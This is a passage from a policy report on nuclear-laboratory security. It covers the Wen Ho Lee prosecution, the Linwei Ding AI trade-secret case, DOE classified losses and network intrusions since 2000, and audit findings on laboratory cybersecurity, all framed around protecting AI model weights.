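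The W-88 inquiry had produced no evidence that Lee gave anything to China, so prosecutors had to infer his motive from the copying. By the summer of 2000 they were suggesting that he might have wanted to impress possible employers in places such as Singapore or Switzerland, according to the newspaper article *U.S. Blunders Undermined Lee Case*. If that was his motive, prosecutors would have had difficulty convincing a jury that he meant to help a foreign government.

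Robert Vrooman, a former counterintelligence officer at Los Alamos, said investigators had singled Lee out because he was Chinese American. The defence asked for documents to support this claim, and Judge Parker ordered the government to produce them.

Some evidence supported Vrooman's accusation. A DOE investigative plan from June 1995 had proposed starting with American citizens "of Chinese heritage" who had worked on the design. Bellows's team found that nobody had carried out this part of the plan. It concluded that Lee's name kept coming up because of his contact with the earlier espionage suspect and because the FBI was already looking into him. Secrecy News (2001), a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, called this part of the review weak because Bellows did not seem to have interviewed the accusers. But the uncensored passages suggest his team did interview at least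 one of them, in September 1999.

Bellows's explanation plausibly accounts for the choice of Lee, but the plan shows that at least one official was willing to use ancestry as a starting point. The case ended before a court could decide the question.

**The risk of a public trial.** Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, a judge decides before trial which classified information the defence may use. The government can substitute a summary or an edited version only if the defendant can make substantially the same case with it. If the government refuses to release information the judge considers necessary, the judge can dismiss charges.

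Lee's lawyers planned to argue that the copied data contained significant flaws. They could hardly have done this without discussing in court how the codes worked. According to Democracy Now!, Reno and Freeh later told senators that the government would probably have won at trial, but that they had feared exposing secrets. The law could therefore have forced the government to choose between convicting Lee and protecting the copied information.

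On 24 August Parker decided to grant bail, ruling that the evidence no longer had the "requisite clarity and persuasive character" to justify holding Lee (US District Court for the District of New Mexico, 2000). The government appealed, and Lee stayed in jail while the two sides negotiated.

### The plea, the apology and the settlement

On 13 September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to Count 57. He admitted that in 1994 he had put a file of defence information on a tape and had knowingly kept it outside the weapons design area. Parker sentenced him to the 278 days he had already served and dismissed the other 58 counts.

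In return, Lee agreed to explain under oath what he had done with the seven tapes. Government investigators could question him for ten days, and he had to remain available for a year. If he knowingly lied about the tapes, the deal would be void. The prosecutor, George Stamboulidis, argued that convicting Lee on every count might have put him in prison for many years without revealing where the tapes were. The US District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2000) also records him saying that the deal avoided disclosing nuclear secrets at a trial.

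Parker asked why the government was now willing to release, without restrictions, a man it had recently called extremely dangerous. Stamboulidis replied that Lee had given sworn assurances and would be in much worse trouble if they were false. The judge was not satisfied, and noted that the deal came shortly before the government was due to give him a large volume of documents, which it would no longer have to disclose.

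Parker then told Lee "I sincerely apologize to you" for the unfair way the government had held him. He said officials in Washington had embarrassed the whole country. But he also said that Lee had committed a serious crime, that a jury might have convicted him, and that 278 days in custody was not an unjust punishment. He objected mainly to the detention before trial and the way prosecutors had obtained it.

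President Clinton said the next day that the case was "quite troubling" (Salon, 2000). Senator Richard Shelby, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, called the remark bizarre because Clinton's national security adviser had attended the meeting where officials decided to prosecute.

Lee had sued the government in 1999 for leaking private information about him to reporters. In June 2006 he settled for $1.645 million. The government paid $895,000 for his legal fees and taxes, without admitting wrongdoing. Five news organisations paid the remaining $750,000, although they were not defendants. Judges had held several of their reporters in contempt for refusing to name their sources.

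### What nobody explained

Lee told investigators that he had thrown the tapes away at the laboratory. FBI agents searched the local landfill in late 2000 but did not recover them. His account may be true, but it is almost impossible to check, and even finding the original tapes would not prove that he had made no other copies.

His motive is also uncertain. StrategyPage reported in January 2000 that Lee had made the tapes so he could review the files at home. In his 2001 memoir, *My Country Versus Me*, he wrote that they were backups he made because he had once lost files when the laboratory changed its computer system. Either reason might lead a scientist to copy files, but neither explains why he needed so much of the weapons division's work, including descriptions of real warheads. Senator Orrin Hatch said he had heard no plausible explanation.

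Some politicians continued to believe that Lee was a spy. In December 2001 Senator Arlen Specter said his subcommittee's reports contained "substantial evidence to that effect" (Congressional Record, 2001). Most of the public evidence concerns Lee's contacts and his unreported meetings with foreign scientists. It justifies suspicion but does not show that he gave anyone a tape.

### Other laboratory cases

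Prosecutors did better when a suspect confessed or when they could charge a simpler offence.

| Scientist | Conviction | Recipient of the information | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Lee | Passing secrets on laser fusion, 1997 plea | Chinese scientists, by his own admission | A year in a halfway house and a fine |
| Wen Ho Lee | Keeping defence information, 2000 plea | Unknown, possibly nobody | 278 days, already served |
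| Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni | Passing nuclear weapons data, 2013 plea | An undercover FBI agent | Five years in prison |
| Turab Lookman | Lying about a Chinese talent programme, 2020 plea | None alleged | Five years' probation and a $75,000 fine |

About two decades after leaving Los Alamos in 1988, Mascheroni offered to help Venezuela build a nuclear weapon. The supposed Venezuelan official he dealt with was an FBI agent, and Venezuela's government was not involved. The sting gave prosecutors direct evidence of what Mascheroni intended and who received the information, which an investigation that begins after files have been taken can seldom provide.

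Lookman, a materials physicist at Los Alamos, falsely denied that he had been recruited by China's Thousand Talents programme. Prosecutors could convict him by proving that he lied, without showing that he had passed on any research.

### What a court could prove about a stolen model

The closest recent comparison is the case of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information about the company's AI computing systems to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. China Money Network reported in *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) that he was also founding his own AI company in China.

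In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions. He found too little evidence that Ding had intended or known that the theft would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stand, but Ding is appealing, as MLex reported in *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

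Ding's purpose was much easier to prove than Wen Ho Lee's because Ding had told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Prosecutors still could not prove the link to the Chinese state, even though he had applied to a talent programme run by the Shanghai city government.

A laboratory scientist who copied a model's weights would probably leave better evidence of the copying than of the motive. If the scientist had no start-up and kept quiet, prosecutors might prove only unauthorised possession. If the model were classified, they would also face the disclosure problem they had in Lee's case, since the defence could demand to examine the model to argue that it was less capable than the government said.

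Prosecution is also slow. Five years passed between the tape in Count 57 and Lee's indictment. A thief could use a stolen model throughout such a delay, and a conviction would not recover the file. The threat of prison may deter some employees, but it has little effect on a foreign intelligence officer who breaks in from abroad.

A laboratory is more likely to limit the damage if it restricts who can copy a large file, records every copy and has someone check the records promptly. Lee's case is good evidence for this. He had signed forms that allowed a search in 1995, and if investigators had looked at his files then, they could have removed his access two years before he made the 1997 tape.

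## Losses and network intrusions since 2000

Since the Wen Ho Lee case, most classified losses DOE has acknowledged have involved people with legitimate access who mishandled or stole a disk, document or piece of equipment. Outsiders have broken into DOE networks many times, but in nearly every case with public details they reached only unclassified systems, usually office ones, and the most common loss was personal data. No public account describes the theft of an AI model.

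| Date and place | What was lost or reached | Classified? | How it came to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2000, Los Alamos | Two hard drives of weapons data, missing for weeks | Yes | Staff checked a vault during a wildfire | Tighter control of vaults and portable media |
| 2005, NNSA office in Albuquerque | Personal data on about 1,500 workers | No | Congressional hearing in June 2006 | One reason for the removal of the NNSA's head |
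| July 2006, Los Alamos | Printouts and a thumb drive | Yes | Police drug raid in October | Fines, a compliance order, blocked computer ports |
| October 2007, Oak Ridge | Personal data on past visitors | No | Laboratory announcement in December | Warning letters to about 12,000 people |
| April 2011, Oak Ridge | A few megabytes of unidentified data | No | Staff saw data leaving | Internet access cut for several days |
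| July 2013, DOE headquarters | Personnel data on more than 104,000 people | No | DOE told its staff in August | Credit monitoring for victims |
| 2020, DOE and NNSA (SolarWinds) | Business networks | No, according to DOE | A security company found the tampered software | DOE disconnected the software |
| Summer 2022, three laboratories | Attempts to steal scientists' passwords | No known access | Reuters investigation | US charges against two Russians |
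| June 2023, a laboratory contractor and a waste site | Personal records | No known access | Wider attack on file-transfer software | DOE told Congress and investigators |
| November 2023, Idaho | Data on about 45,000 employees and relatives | No | Hackers posted the data online | Federal investigation |
| September 2024, three unnamed laboratories | Not public | Not public | Federal advisory in August 2026 | Seizure of the hackers' web domains |
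| July 2025, NNSA, Fermilab and others (SharePoint) | A "very small number" of systems | None known | Wider attack on Microsoft software | DOE restored the systems |

### The drives behind the photocopier

On 7 May 2000, as a wildfire approached Los Alamos, staff checking a vault in the weapons design area found that two hard drives were missing. The drives belonged to the Nuclear Emergency Search Team, which would try to find and disarm a terrorist's bomb, and contained technical details of American and foreign weapons. The laboratory searched for more than three weeks before it told DOE.

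Searchers found the drives on 16 June behind a photocopier, in an area they had already checked. The FBI found no evidence of espionage, and prosecutors charged nobody. Investigators never established who had moved the drives, partly because people with access to the vault did not have to sign them out. DOE then tightened its rules on entering vaults and tracking portable media. Four years later, a false alarm about two more disks reported missing shut down most of the laboratory.

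### A drug raid in 2006

Police in Los Alamos discovered the next big loss on 17 October 2006, when they searched a trailer in a drug case against one of its occupants and found a thumb drive of classified files. It belonged to another occupant, Jessica Quintana, who had worked for a subcontractor, scanning classified documents into an electronic archive.

Quintana had printed some documents on 27 July, copied others to the drive and carried everything home in a backpack, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Los Alamos National Laboratory Contractor Pleads Guilty to Removing Classified Information* (2007). SC Media reported that she wanted to catch up on her work. Swartz's *Ex-Los Alamos archivist sentenced* reports about 200 pages of printouts. Investigators did not accuse her of giving them to anyone.

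DOE's inspector general, Gregory Friedman, interviewed more than 80 people about how Quintana had done it. His *Selected Controls over Classified Information at the Los Alamos National Laboratory* describes a room with strong outer security but very little protection inside. The classified computers had working USB ports and stood in unlocked racks, which the scanning staff opened to restart machines. Quintana could use a classified printer that she did not need for her job, and the room was too noisy for colleagues to hear it running. At least one unclassified computer in the same room had open ports and an internet connection.

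After the Lee case in 1999, the energy secretary ordered Los Alamos and similar sites to make it physically impossible to move classified data to unclassified devices. Friedman found that many of the laboratory's more than 2,700 classified work areas still had open ports seven years later. The laboratory had spent tens of millions of dollars on security upgrades without closing them all. SC Media reported that the laboratory disabled the ports after the raid, in some cases with glue.

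Quintana pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and received two years' probation. The NNSA proposed a $3 million penalty for the University of California, the largest DOE had ever assessed, and $300,000 for Los Alamos National Security, which had replaced the university as operator, according to GovTech's *Department of Energy Initiates Formal Enforcement Action in Los Alamos National Laboratory*. The penalties probably differed because the new company had been in charge for only eight weeks when Quintana took the files. On 12 July 2007, according to the Office of Enforcement and Oversight, DOE also ordered the company to fix specific weaknesses by set dates or risk fines of up to $100,000 a day for each violation.

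In January 2007 Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman removed the head of the NNSA, Linton Brooks, because of repeated security failures. One was the 2005 theft of workers' personal data in Albuquerque, which Bodman did not learn about until roughly eight months later.

### Smaller classified losses

In December 2012, Los Alamos employees at the Nevada test site found that a classified shipment from 2007 did not match its paperwork. An item of secret weapons data was missing. The NNSA fined the laboratory's contractor $192,500 in July 2015, according to Exchange Monitor.

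DOE has taken action over classified information at many other sites. Its list of enforcement cases includes Sandia, Livermore and the Y-12 weapons plant, as well as an incident at Idaho in which staff put classified information on computers not approved for it, and an unauthorised disclosure at Oak Ridge. In the most recent case, at the Kansas City weapons-parts plant, people without the right clearance or a need to know received classified information. The plant's operator settled with the government on 28 August 2025 (DOE, *Settlement Agreement, Honeywell Federal Manufacturing and Technologies, LLC*, 2025).

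Most of these cases look like carelessness, but a few people tried to sell or give away secrets. Roy Oakley, a labourer at a former uranium enrichment plant near Oak Ridge, took pieces of classified equipment and offered them to France. He sold them to an undercover FBI agent in 2007 and received six years in prison. Marjorie Mascheroni, who had also worked at Los Alamos, received a year and a day in prison for her part in her husband Pedro's offer to the supposed Venezuelan official, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Los Alamos National Laboratory Worker Sentenced for Violating Atomic Energy Act* (2014).

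### Emails that fooled the staff

The two best-known intrusions at Oak Ridge both began with phishing, in which an attacker sends a message that tricks the reader into opening a harmful file or link. In October 2007, laboratory staff received about 1,100 such emails, some disguised as conference announcements or government notices. Eleven people opened the attachments, and the intruders reached a database of people who had visited the laboratory between 1990 and 2004, which included their dates of birth and Social Security numbers. The laboratory's director described the attack as part of a coordinated attempt on several American institutions.

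In April 2011 about 530 employees received an email that appeared to come from the human resources department. Fifty-seven clicked the link, and the attackers infected two computers through an unknown flaw in the web browser. A few days later staff noticed data leaving the network and disconnected the laboratory from the internet. They estimated the loss at a few megabytes but could not read the stolen data because the attackers had encrypted it first. Pacific Northwest and Jefferson Lab also cut their internet connections that July after separate attacks.

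The laboratory's quick response in 2011 probably limited the damage, but it also kept thousands of scientists offline for days. A laboratory can't do that every time an employee clicks on a malicious link.

The 2013 breach affected far more people. Intruders got into a personnel system at DOE headquarters and took names, dates of birth, Social Security numbers and some bank details. DOE first put the number of victims at about 14,000, then raised it to 53,000 and finally to more than 104,000. US prosecutors later charged a British man, Lauri Love, with breaking into DOE and several other agencies, but an English court blocked his extradition in 2018.

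A foreign intelligence service can use personnel records to choose whom to approach, such as an employee with money problems or relatives abroad, and to write more convincing phishing emails.

Reuters reported that a Russian hacking group called Cold River created fake login pages for Brookhaven, Argonne and Livermore and emailed nuclear scientists there in August and September 2022 to get their passwords. Reuters could not determine whether any of the scientists had entered a password. In December 2023 the United States charged two men, one of them an officer of Russia's security service, the FSB, over a wider campaign whose targets included DOE facilities.

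### Attacks through other companies' software

Most of the big intrusions since 2020 have come through products that thousands of other organisations also use. In the SolarWinds attack, Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in an update to widely used network management software. About 18,000 customers installed it, and the attackers then explored the networks of a much smaller number. DOE said in December 2020 that the code had reached only its business networks and had not affected national security work at the NNSA, but Politico reported that officials had found suspicious activity at Los Alamos and Sandia.

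In June 2023 criminals exploited a flaw in a popular file-transfer program to obtain records from a contractor that works with Oak Ridge and other laboratories, and from a nuclear waste site, according to Ponca City News' *Cyberattack hits US national lab, nuclear waste site*. That November a hacking group called SiegedSec took employee data from a personnel system that an outside vendor ran for Idaho National Laboratory, and offered to take the data down if the laboratory would research real-life "catgirls". The stolen data included addresses, Social Security numbers and bank details, according to CS Hub's *Data breach at US nuclear energy firm leaks sensitive employee information*.

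The SharePoint attack was more serious because it reached the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), DOE's nuclear weapons agency. SharePoint is Microsoft software for storing and sharing an organisation's documents. Cyber Daily reported that attackers began using a flaw in it against DOE, including the NNSA, on 18 July 2025, and that Microsoft released a fix a day later. The flaw affected copies that customers ran on their own servers. According to ProPublica, DOE said that it had suffered little because it mostly used Microsoft's cloud version, and that it knew of no sensitive or classified information that was compromised.

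Attacks on Microsoft SharePoint servers hit more than 400 organisations around the world. Microsoft blamed at least some of the attacks on three groups based in China, two of which it said the Chinese government sponsored. Insurance Journal's *Fermi National Accelerator Laboratory Hit in Cyberattack Targeting SharePoint* (2025) quotes a DOE spokesperson as saying that attackers "did attempt to access" Fermilab's servers. The spokesperson said that the impact was minimal and that the servers were back online, so the attackers evidently caused some disruption.

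ExecutiveBiz later reported that the attackers had also breached the Kansas City plant, which makes about 80 per cent of the non-nuclear parts in American nuclear weapons. Reports differ on whether the breach happened in July or August, and none shows that the attackers reached the plant's production machinery or classified designs.

### Three laboratories in 2024, disclosed in 2026

In September 2024 a Chinese group used previously unknown flaws in a product from the software company Ivanti to attack three DOE laboratories, the National Institutes of Health and other targets. The public learned of the attacks on the laboratories in August 2026. The FBI, the National Security Agency and a US military cyber unit published a timeline of the group's work in *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

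The agencies did not name the laboratories or describe what the hackers obtained. The hackers probably got in, at least briefly. The timeline labels several other attempts as unsuccessful, including one against DOE in May 2018, but not the 2024 attacks. An FBI affidavit also lists DOE among the group's victims, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *US says Chinese hackers breached Fed, NASA, Justice Department*.

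The company behind the group, Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology, had business ties to China's Ministry of State Security. It ran an automated system that searched the internet for vulnerable computers. The FBI, NSA and CNMF found that the system processed more than two million tasks on one day in 2024. The hackers may therefore have chosen the laboratories deliberately, or they may have discovered that all three used the same faulty product.

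Several other national security bodies disclosed breaches in November 2026. Intruders got into an Air Force cloud system (SecurityWeek, 2026, *Hackers Got Into the Air Force Cloud Computing System*) and an unclassified intelligence system (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*). Reportedly, neither breach reached classified systems or involved a DOE laboratory. By early December, no laboratory appeared to have publicly blamed a breach on that autumn's rise in AI-assisted attacks. Such a breach could still come to light, given how long the 2024 attacks stayed out of public view.

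### Why outsiders and insiders lose different things

Outsiders mostly reach email accounts and document servers because the classified networks are air-gapped. No remote thefts from those networks are publicly known, which is some evidence that air gaps work, but such thefts could have happened and stayed secret.

Quintana had a clearance, a desk in a vault and a reason to handle the documents, and the remaining barriers were mostly rules that she chose to ignore. The size of the data offered more protection in 2006, when a thumb drive typically held a few gigabytes at most. Someone with the same access and an open port could now carry out an entire large model on a portable drive.

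Most of the laboratories' AI models are on unclassified systems, which outsiders have had more success breaking into. Breaking into an office system does not by itself give access to a model's weights, which are on a separate supercomputer with its own login checks. To steal a trillion-parameter model, an intruder would also have to copy hundreds of thousands of times as much data as thieves took from Oak Ridge in 2011.

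In May 2020 intruders used stolen logins to break into several academic supercomputers in Europe, and Britain's national research supercomputer, ARCHER, was offline for more than a week. The open supercomputers at Oak Ridge and Argonne serve similar university researchers, but they also require one-time codes to log in.

### How much of the record is missing

The table contains only a small fraction of the intrusions. It lists two incidents from the four years to October 2014. DOE recorded 1,131 attempted cyberattacks in that period and counted 159 as successful, according to records USA Today obtained in 2015. The 159 included 90 at the Office of Science and 19 at the NNSA. In 53 cases the attackers gained full administrative control of a computer. Many of the 159 may have been minor, such as a single infected laptop.

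The known cases overrepresent thefts of personal data, because organisations usually have to notify people whose Social Security numbers they lose. DOE has no similar duty to tell the public when someone copies an unpublished model or a folder of research results.

DOE has good reasons to keep a breach of a classified network secret, because an announcement would help the attacker judge what had worked. When insiders cause classified losses, DOE publishes its penalties against contractors, though often years later and with few details. This difference probably makes insiders appear responsible for a larger share of security incidents involving classified information than they are.

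These incidents do not show whether the laboratories are more or less secure than AI companies. A fair comparison would need the number of serious attacks on each, the number that succeeded and some measure of what the attackers took. Companies do not publish those figures, and they can be slow to disclose breaches. An intruder got into OpenAI's internal discussion forum in early 2023, but the public found out only when the New York Times reported it in July 2024.

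## What auditors have found about laboratory cybersecurity and contractors

Audits fill some gaps in the record of breaches, because auditors look for weaknesses whether or not anyone has exploited them. Since 2000, they have repeatedly found that DOE sites had missing software updates, incomplete lists of computers and confusion over who is responsible for security. DOE accepts most of their recommendations and has carried out many, but similar problems keep turning up. The published results mostly concern unclassified systems, which hold most of the laboratories' AI models.

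### Who checks the laboratories

GAO studies particular subjects, often at Congress's request. DOE's Office of Inspector General is part of the department but reports independently, and a 2014 law requires it to evaluate DOE's unclassified cybersecurity every year. The inspector general hires the accounting firm KPMG for some of this work and also uses test results from DOE's own Office of Cyber Assessments. That office tests classified networks too, but outsiders see little of what it finds.

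When the inspector general's staff find a weakness, they send the site a notice that describes the problem, its cause and the possible harm, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). The notice includes recommendations, which the site's managers can accept or reject. Either way, a recommendation stays open until the inspector general is satisfied that the site has fixed the problem. If the problem is missing updates, for example, the site installs them and the testers scan its computers again. The public gets only a summary, which usually doesn't name the sites.

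GAO follows up on its recommendations and eventually marks each one as implemented or not implemented. DOE keeps its own tally, which can differ. In a status list that accompanied its budget request, the Department of Energy (2025) recorded that in 2020 it had completed three recommendations on evaluating contractors' costs, but GAO still counted all three as open.

DOE is slower than most agencies to implement GAO's recommendations. For recommendations four years old, GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2024) puts DOE's implementation rate at 58 per cent, against 75 per cent across the government. GAO can't force an agency to act, but Congress can hold hearings, withhold money or write a recommendation into law.

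### The civilian research computers in 2000

GAO published *Information Security* on 9 June 2000, while Los Alamos was still searching for its two missing hard drives. The report covered unclassified computers used for civilian research, the predecessors of the open machines that now train AI models.

GAO reviewed ten laboratories and a sample of 20 major systems. Seventeen of the systems had no security plan, and 19 had no risk assessment of their own, although eight of the ten laboratories had assessed laboratory-wide risks. Some laboratories' public websites contained information that could help an intruder, partly because DOE had no clear policy on what laboratories could post.

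GAO's staff also tried to break into computer systems at four laboratories. Two had recently taken steps that would stop many casual attackers, but some DOE systems were still vulnerable. Real attackers had recently forced laboratories to disconnect from the internet four times, at least twice for as long as a week.

GAO blamed management more than technology. DOE had no consistent security programme for all its sites, and the officials who supervised the laboratories did few on-site reviews and did not enforce the rules. DOE knew its programme was inadequate and had issued a new policy and a five-year plan.

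### The weapons agency in 2022

In GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022), auditors examined the NNSA and the seven contractors that run its sites, including the three weapons laboratories. They looked for six basic practices:

- assigning responsibility for managing cybersecurity risks
- having a strategy for managing those risks
- keeping written policies and plans up to date
- assessing risks across the whole organisation
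- identifying shared protections, such as a central login service, that individual systems can rely on
- having a strategy for monitoring risks continuously.

An organisation could complete all six of these management steps and still leave a server without updates. But without the steps, it may not know which servers matter most or who should fix them.

| Kind of computing | Examples | The NNSA's progress | The contractors' progress |
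|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Office systems and computers for designing weapons | Four practices complete, two partly complete | Three complete, three incomplete |
| Industrial | Factory equipment and building controls | None complete | The NNSA was still writing their guidance |
| Weapons | Computers inside weapons or connected to them | Most in place, but no risk strategy | The NNSA was still writing their guidance |

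Industrial computing was the furthest behind, partly because the NNSA had not worked out what staff and money it needed. Industrial computing includes building controls, so it probably covers a supercomputer's cooling plant.

GAO also examined who was checking the cybersecurity of subcontractors, which supply the laboratories with equipment and services and sometimes hold sensitive information. The NNSA's rules made the main contractors responsible for these checks, but three of the seven did not believe their contracts required them. An NNSA official had proposed grading contractors on this oversight each year, but the agency could not show GAO that it had adopted the proposal.

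The NNSA accepted all nine of GAO's recommendations, and GAO has closed them all as implemented. In December 2022 the NNSA told contractors explicitly that they had to check their subcontractors' cybersecurity. It wrote a risk strategy for weapons computing in 2023 and a business case for protecting industrial systems in early 2024. A revised directive in September 2024 addressed much of the rest and made checking subcontractors part of each contractor's annual evaluation.

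After these changes, a contractor can no longer plausibly claim that it is not responsible for its subcontractors' security. But GAO closed most of the recommendations because of new documents, which do not show how well all seven contractors now follow them. One closure seems lenient. GAO had wanted the directive to require third-party checks of contractors' and subcontractors' security, but it closed that recommendation because contractors must now run monitoring programmes approved by federal officials, which are not clearly equivalent to third-party checks.

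### The insider-threat programme

DOE set up its Insider Threat Program in 2014. More than eight years later, it had not put seven required measures in place, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2023). For example, it did not make sure that employees were trained to recognise and report a possible threat. Independent reviewers had already given DOE nearly 50 findings and recommendations, but it did not formally track what it had done about them.

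One reason was that DOE had split the programme between two offices. The senior official in charge belonged to the security office, while the counterintelligence office analysed incidents and reported separately to the energy secretary. DOE also budgeted no dedicated money for the contractors at nuclear weapons sites to carry out their part of the programme.

DOE agreed with all seven of GAO's recommendations. In December 2024 it issued a new order that put a single analysis centre under the programme's senior official and set out contractors' duties in more detail. The order also replaced the four vague responsibilities of each site's insider threat working group with 14 specific ones.

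GAO has closed five of the recommendations and considers the other two partly addressed. One is for DOE to assess what staff, money and technology the programme needs. The other is for DOE to set up a system to track reviewers' recommendations. DOE had promised that system by 30 June 2023, according to Exchange Monitor's *Energy Department efforts to root out insider threats still piecemeal*, but in May 2026 GAO was still waiting to see the full system in use. The delay of nearly three years is not encouraging, because tracking recommendations is much easier than detecting spies.

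### The chief information officer's list

DOE's chief information officer sets computing policy for the whole department. GAO's *Chief Information Officer Open Recommendations* (2025) lists nine recommendations that the office had not fully carried out as of May 2025, two of them priorities. The nine included recommendations to write a department-wide strategy for managing cybersecurity risks and to compare the software licences DOE had bought with those it was using. GAO wanted the comparison mainly to save money, but security staff also need to know what software they have before they can update it.

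It is unclear how many of the nine are still open. DOE had made some progress before the list came out. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025) had credited it in April with a revised cybersecurity policy and the new insider-threat order. By July 2026 DOE had 24 priority recommendations of all kinds. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) highlighted nuclear modernisation, environmental liabilities and energy security, but not the department's own cybersecurity. DOE may have dealt with the most urgent cybersecurity items, or GAO may consider the other problems more urgent.

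### What the inspector general's testers found

The inspector general's staff examine individual computers as well as management. In fiscal 2022 they found a site whose firewalls were too open. Officials there said that when working with researchers, they usually allowed open access first and restricted it later, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2023). Another location had 51 system components that its officials could not identify.

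The next year's tests found more equipment that sites had lost track of. One site had left 310 servers off its inventory. Five locations were using 227 cloud systems, although DOE had known of only 103. At six locations, 437 of the 634 servers tested lacked important security updates that were overdue under the sites' own deadlines (DOE Office of Inspector General, *The Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program*, 2024).

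Some sites got worse after a warning. DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy’s Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2025) reports that at one site, testers found just over 510 weaknesses from missing updates on ten servers in fiscal 2023 and 660 on 17 servers a year later.

Each year, six sites also get a more detailed review, scored on a five-level scale. At level 1 a site improvises, at level 3 it applies a control consistently, and at level 4 it also measures how well the control works. The White House budget office counts level 4 or above as effective. The table shows the fiscal 2024 results for the controls that matter most for protecting model weights.

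| Control | Sites at level 4 or 5 | Sites at level 3 | Sites at level 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant login for ordinary users | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Phishing-resistant login for administrators | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Limits on administrators' accounts, with regular review | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Detecting and analysing incidents | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Preventing data theft over the network | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Most of the six sites checked logins well, but none was rated effective at controlling administrators or stopping data from leaving. Login checks would not stop insiders from taking model weights, because insiders already have logins. The ratings are strict, however: a site that has defences and uses them, but does not measure their performance, is rated level 3, which falls short of effective. The inspector general did not name the sites, so some or all of them may not be laboratories.

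### Why the yearly totals are not a score

The table below gives the inspector general's totals. "Earlier recommendations" are those still open from previous years when each review began.

| Fiscal year | Locations tested | Earlier recommendations | Recommendations issued that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 27 | 23 of 61 closed, 38 still open | 35 new |
| 2023 | 28 | 45 of 73 closed, 28 still open | 39 new |
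| 2024 | 29 | 19 of 63 closed, 44 still open | 79 new |
| 2025 | Not in the public summary | 15 or 32 closed | 73, of which 55 were new and 18 repeated |

The fiscal 2025 results come from the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses Identified With the Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2026), a letter dated 9 March. The inspector general issued 33 findings, 13 of them repeated from earlier years. Three of the 33 were already being tracked in other reports, and the remaining 30 contained the 73 recommendations. Managers at two locations rejected nine of the recommendations, but the inspector general kept those open. The two figures for closed recommendations come from the semiannual report, where the text gives 15 but the entries in a table add up to 32.

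The inspector general chooses which systems to test by judgement, not at random, and warns that the results may not represent DOE as a whole. Testing one badly run site can make a year look like a general decline, so the totals in the table do not show that security collapsed in 2024 and partly recovered in 2025. Recommendations also vary in importance. One may concern a single password setting and another hundreds of computers without updates.

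Timing also affects the figures. In fiscal 2024, three sites asked the inspector general not to retest their old problems because they had not finished fixing them, so the related recommendations stayed open.

The method of counting also changed, so the apparent fall from 120 open recommendations to 73 is not good evidence of improvement. The 120 open at the end of fiscal 2024 included some from separate audits, while the fiscal 2025 letter left out recommendations that the inspector general was tracking in other reports. One of the separate audits produced at least 18 recommendations on computers at the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal electricity supplier in the Northwest, and all 18 were still open in March 2026.

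The repeated findings are more informative because they show that a site knew about a weakness and had not fully fixed it. Of the 73 recommendations in the fiscal 2025 letter, 24 went to the Office of Science and its sites, and 11 of those were repeats. The NNSA and its sites received 22, including three repeats. The National Laboratory of the Rockies, one of the few laboratories that the DOE Office of Inspector General names, received two more repeats. Two recommendations from an August 2023 audit of Los Alamos's unclassified cybersecurity were also still open in March 2026.

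The inspector general has good reason to withhold most of the details, since a list of unfixed weaknesses would help attackers. In the fiscal 2025 letter, it withheld even the status of individual findings. But without these details, a company or university deciding where to keep an unreleased model can't use the audits to compare laboratories or to tell whether a weakness affects a supercomputer or an office printer.

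### How the contracts keep the problems going

DOE spends about 90 per cent of its budget on contracts, and a new federal security rule binds a laboratory's contractor only once it is in the contract. This has slowed the adoption of one federal standard. In September 2020 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets federal computer security standards, revised its main catalogue of security controls. Agencies normally have a year to adopt such a revision. In fiscal 2024, the DOE Office of Inspector General found that four of the six sites it reviewed in detail had still not finished adopting it. Those four sites were running 82 of their 101 systems under the old version, and at least 57 of those systems handled controlled unclassified information.

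KPMG found the same problem across the department in an audit that the inspector general issued in May 2026. The public summary, *The Department of Energy's Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program* (DOE Office of Inspector General, 2026), describes outdated contracts and policies and gaps in the standard terms for contractors and subcontractors. A laboratory can therefore comply with its contract without meeting current federal rules. DOE also lacked a complete inventory of its information systems.

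Money is another obstacle. DOE reimburses its contractors' approved costs, so a contractor does not normally pay for a new security tool out of its profits, but the tool must compete with research for a limited laboratory budget. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2025) reports that some site officials have resisted the chief information officer's requests as "unfunded mandates". The performance fee does little to change their priorities, since cybersecurity affects only a small part of it at Los Alamos.

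Authority is also unclear, because some sites take instructions on cybersecurity only from the local federal office and not from the chief information officer. It can be unclear within a site too. At one location, 13 of 25 sampled administrators had missed their yearly security training but still had working accounts, and the cybersecurity team had no authority to disable those accounts.

DOE lost more than 3,500 of its 15,705 federal employees in 2025, over a fifth, so it now has fewer people to resolve this.

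One advantage of DOE's decentralised system is that its cybersecurity order lets each part of the department choose protections that suit its work and the threats it faces, which avoids the uniform rules that Panofsky criticised in 1999. But that flexibility does not excuse leaving servers out of an inventory or failing to install updates that a site's own policy required.

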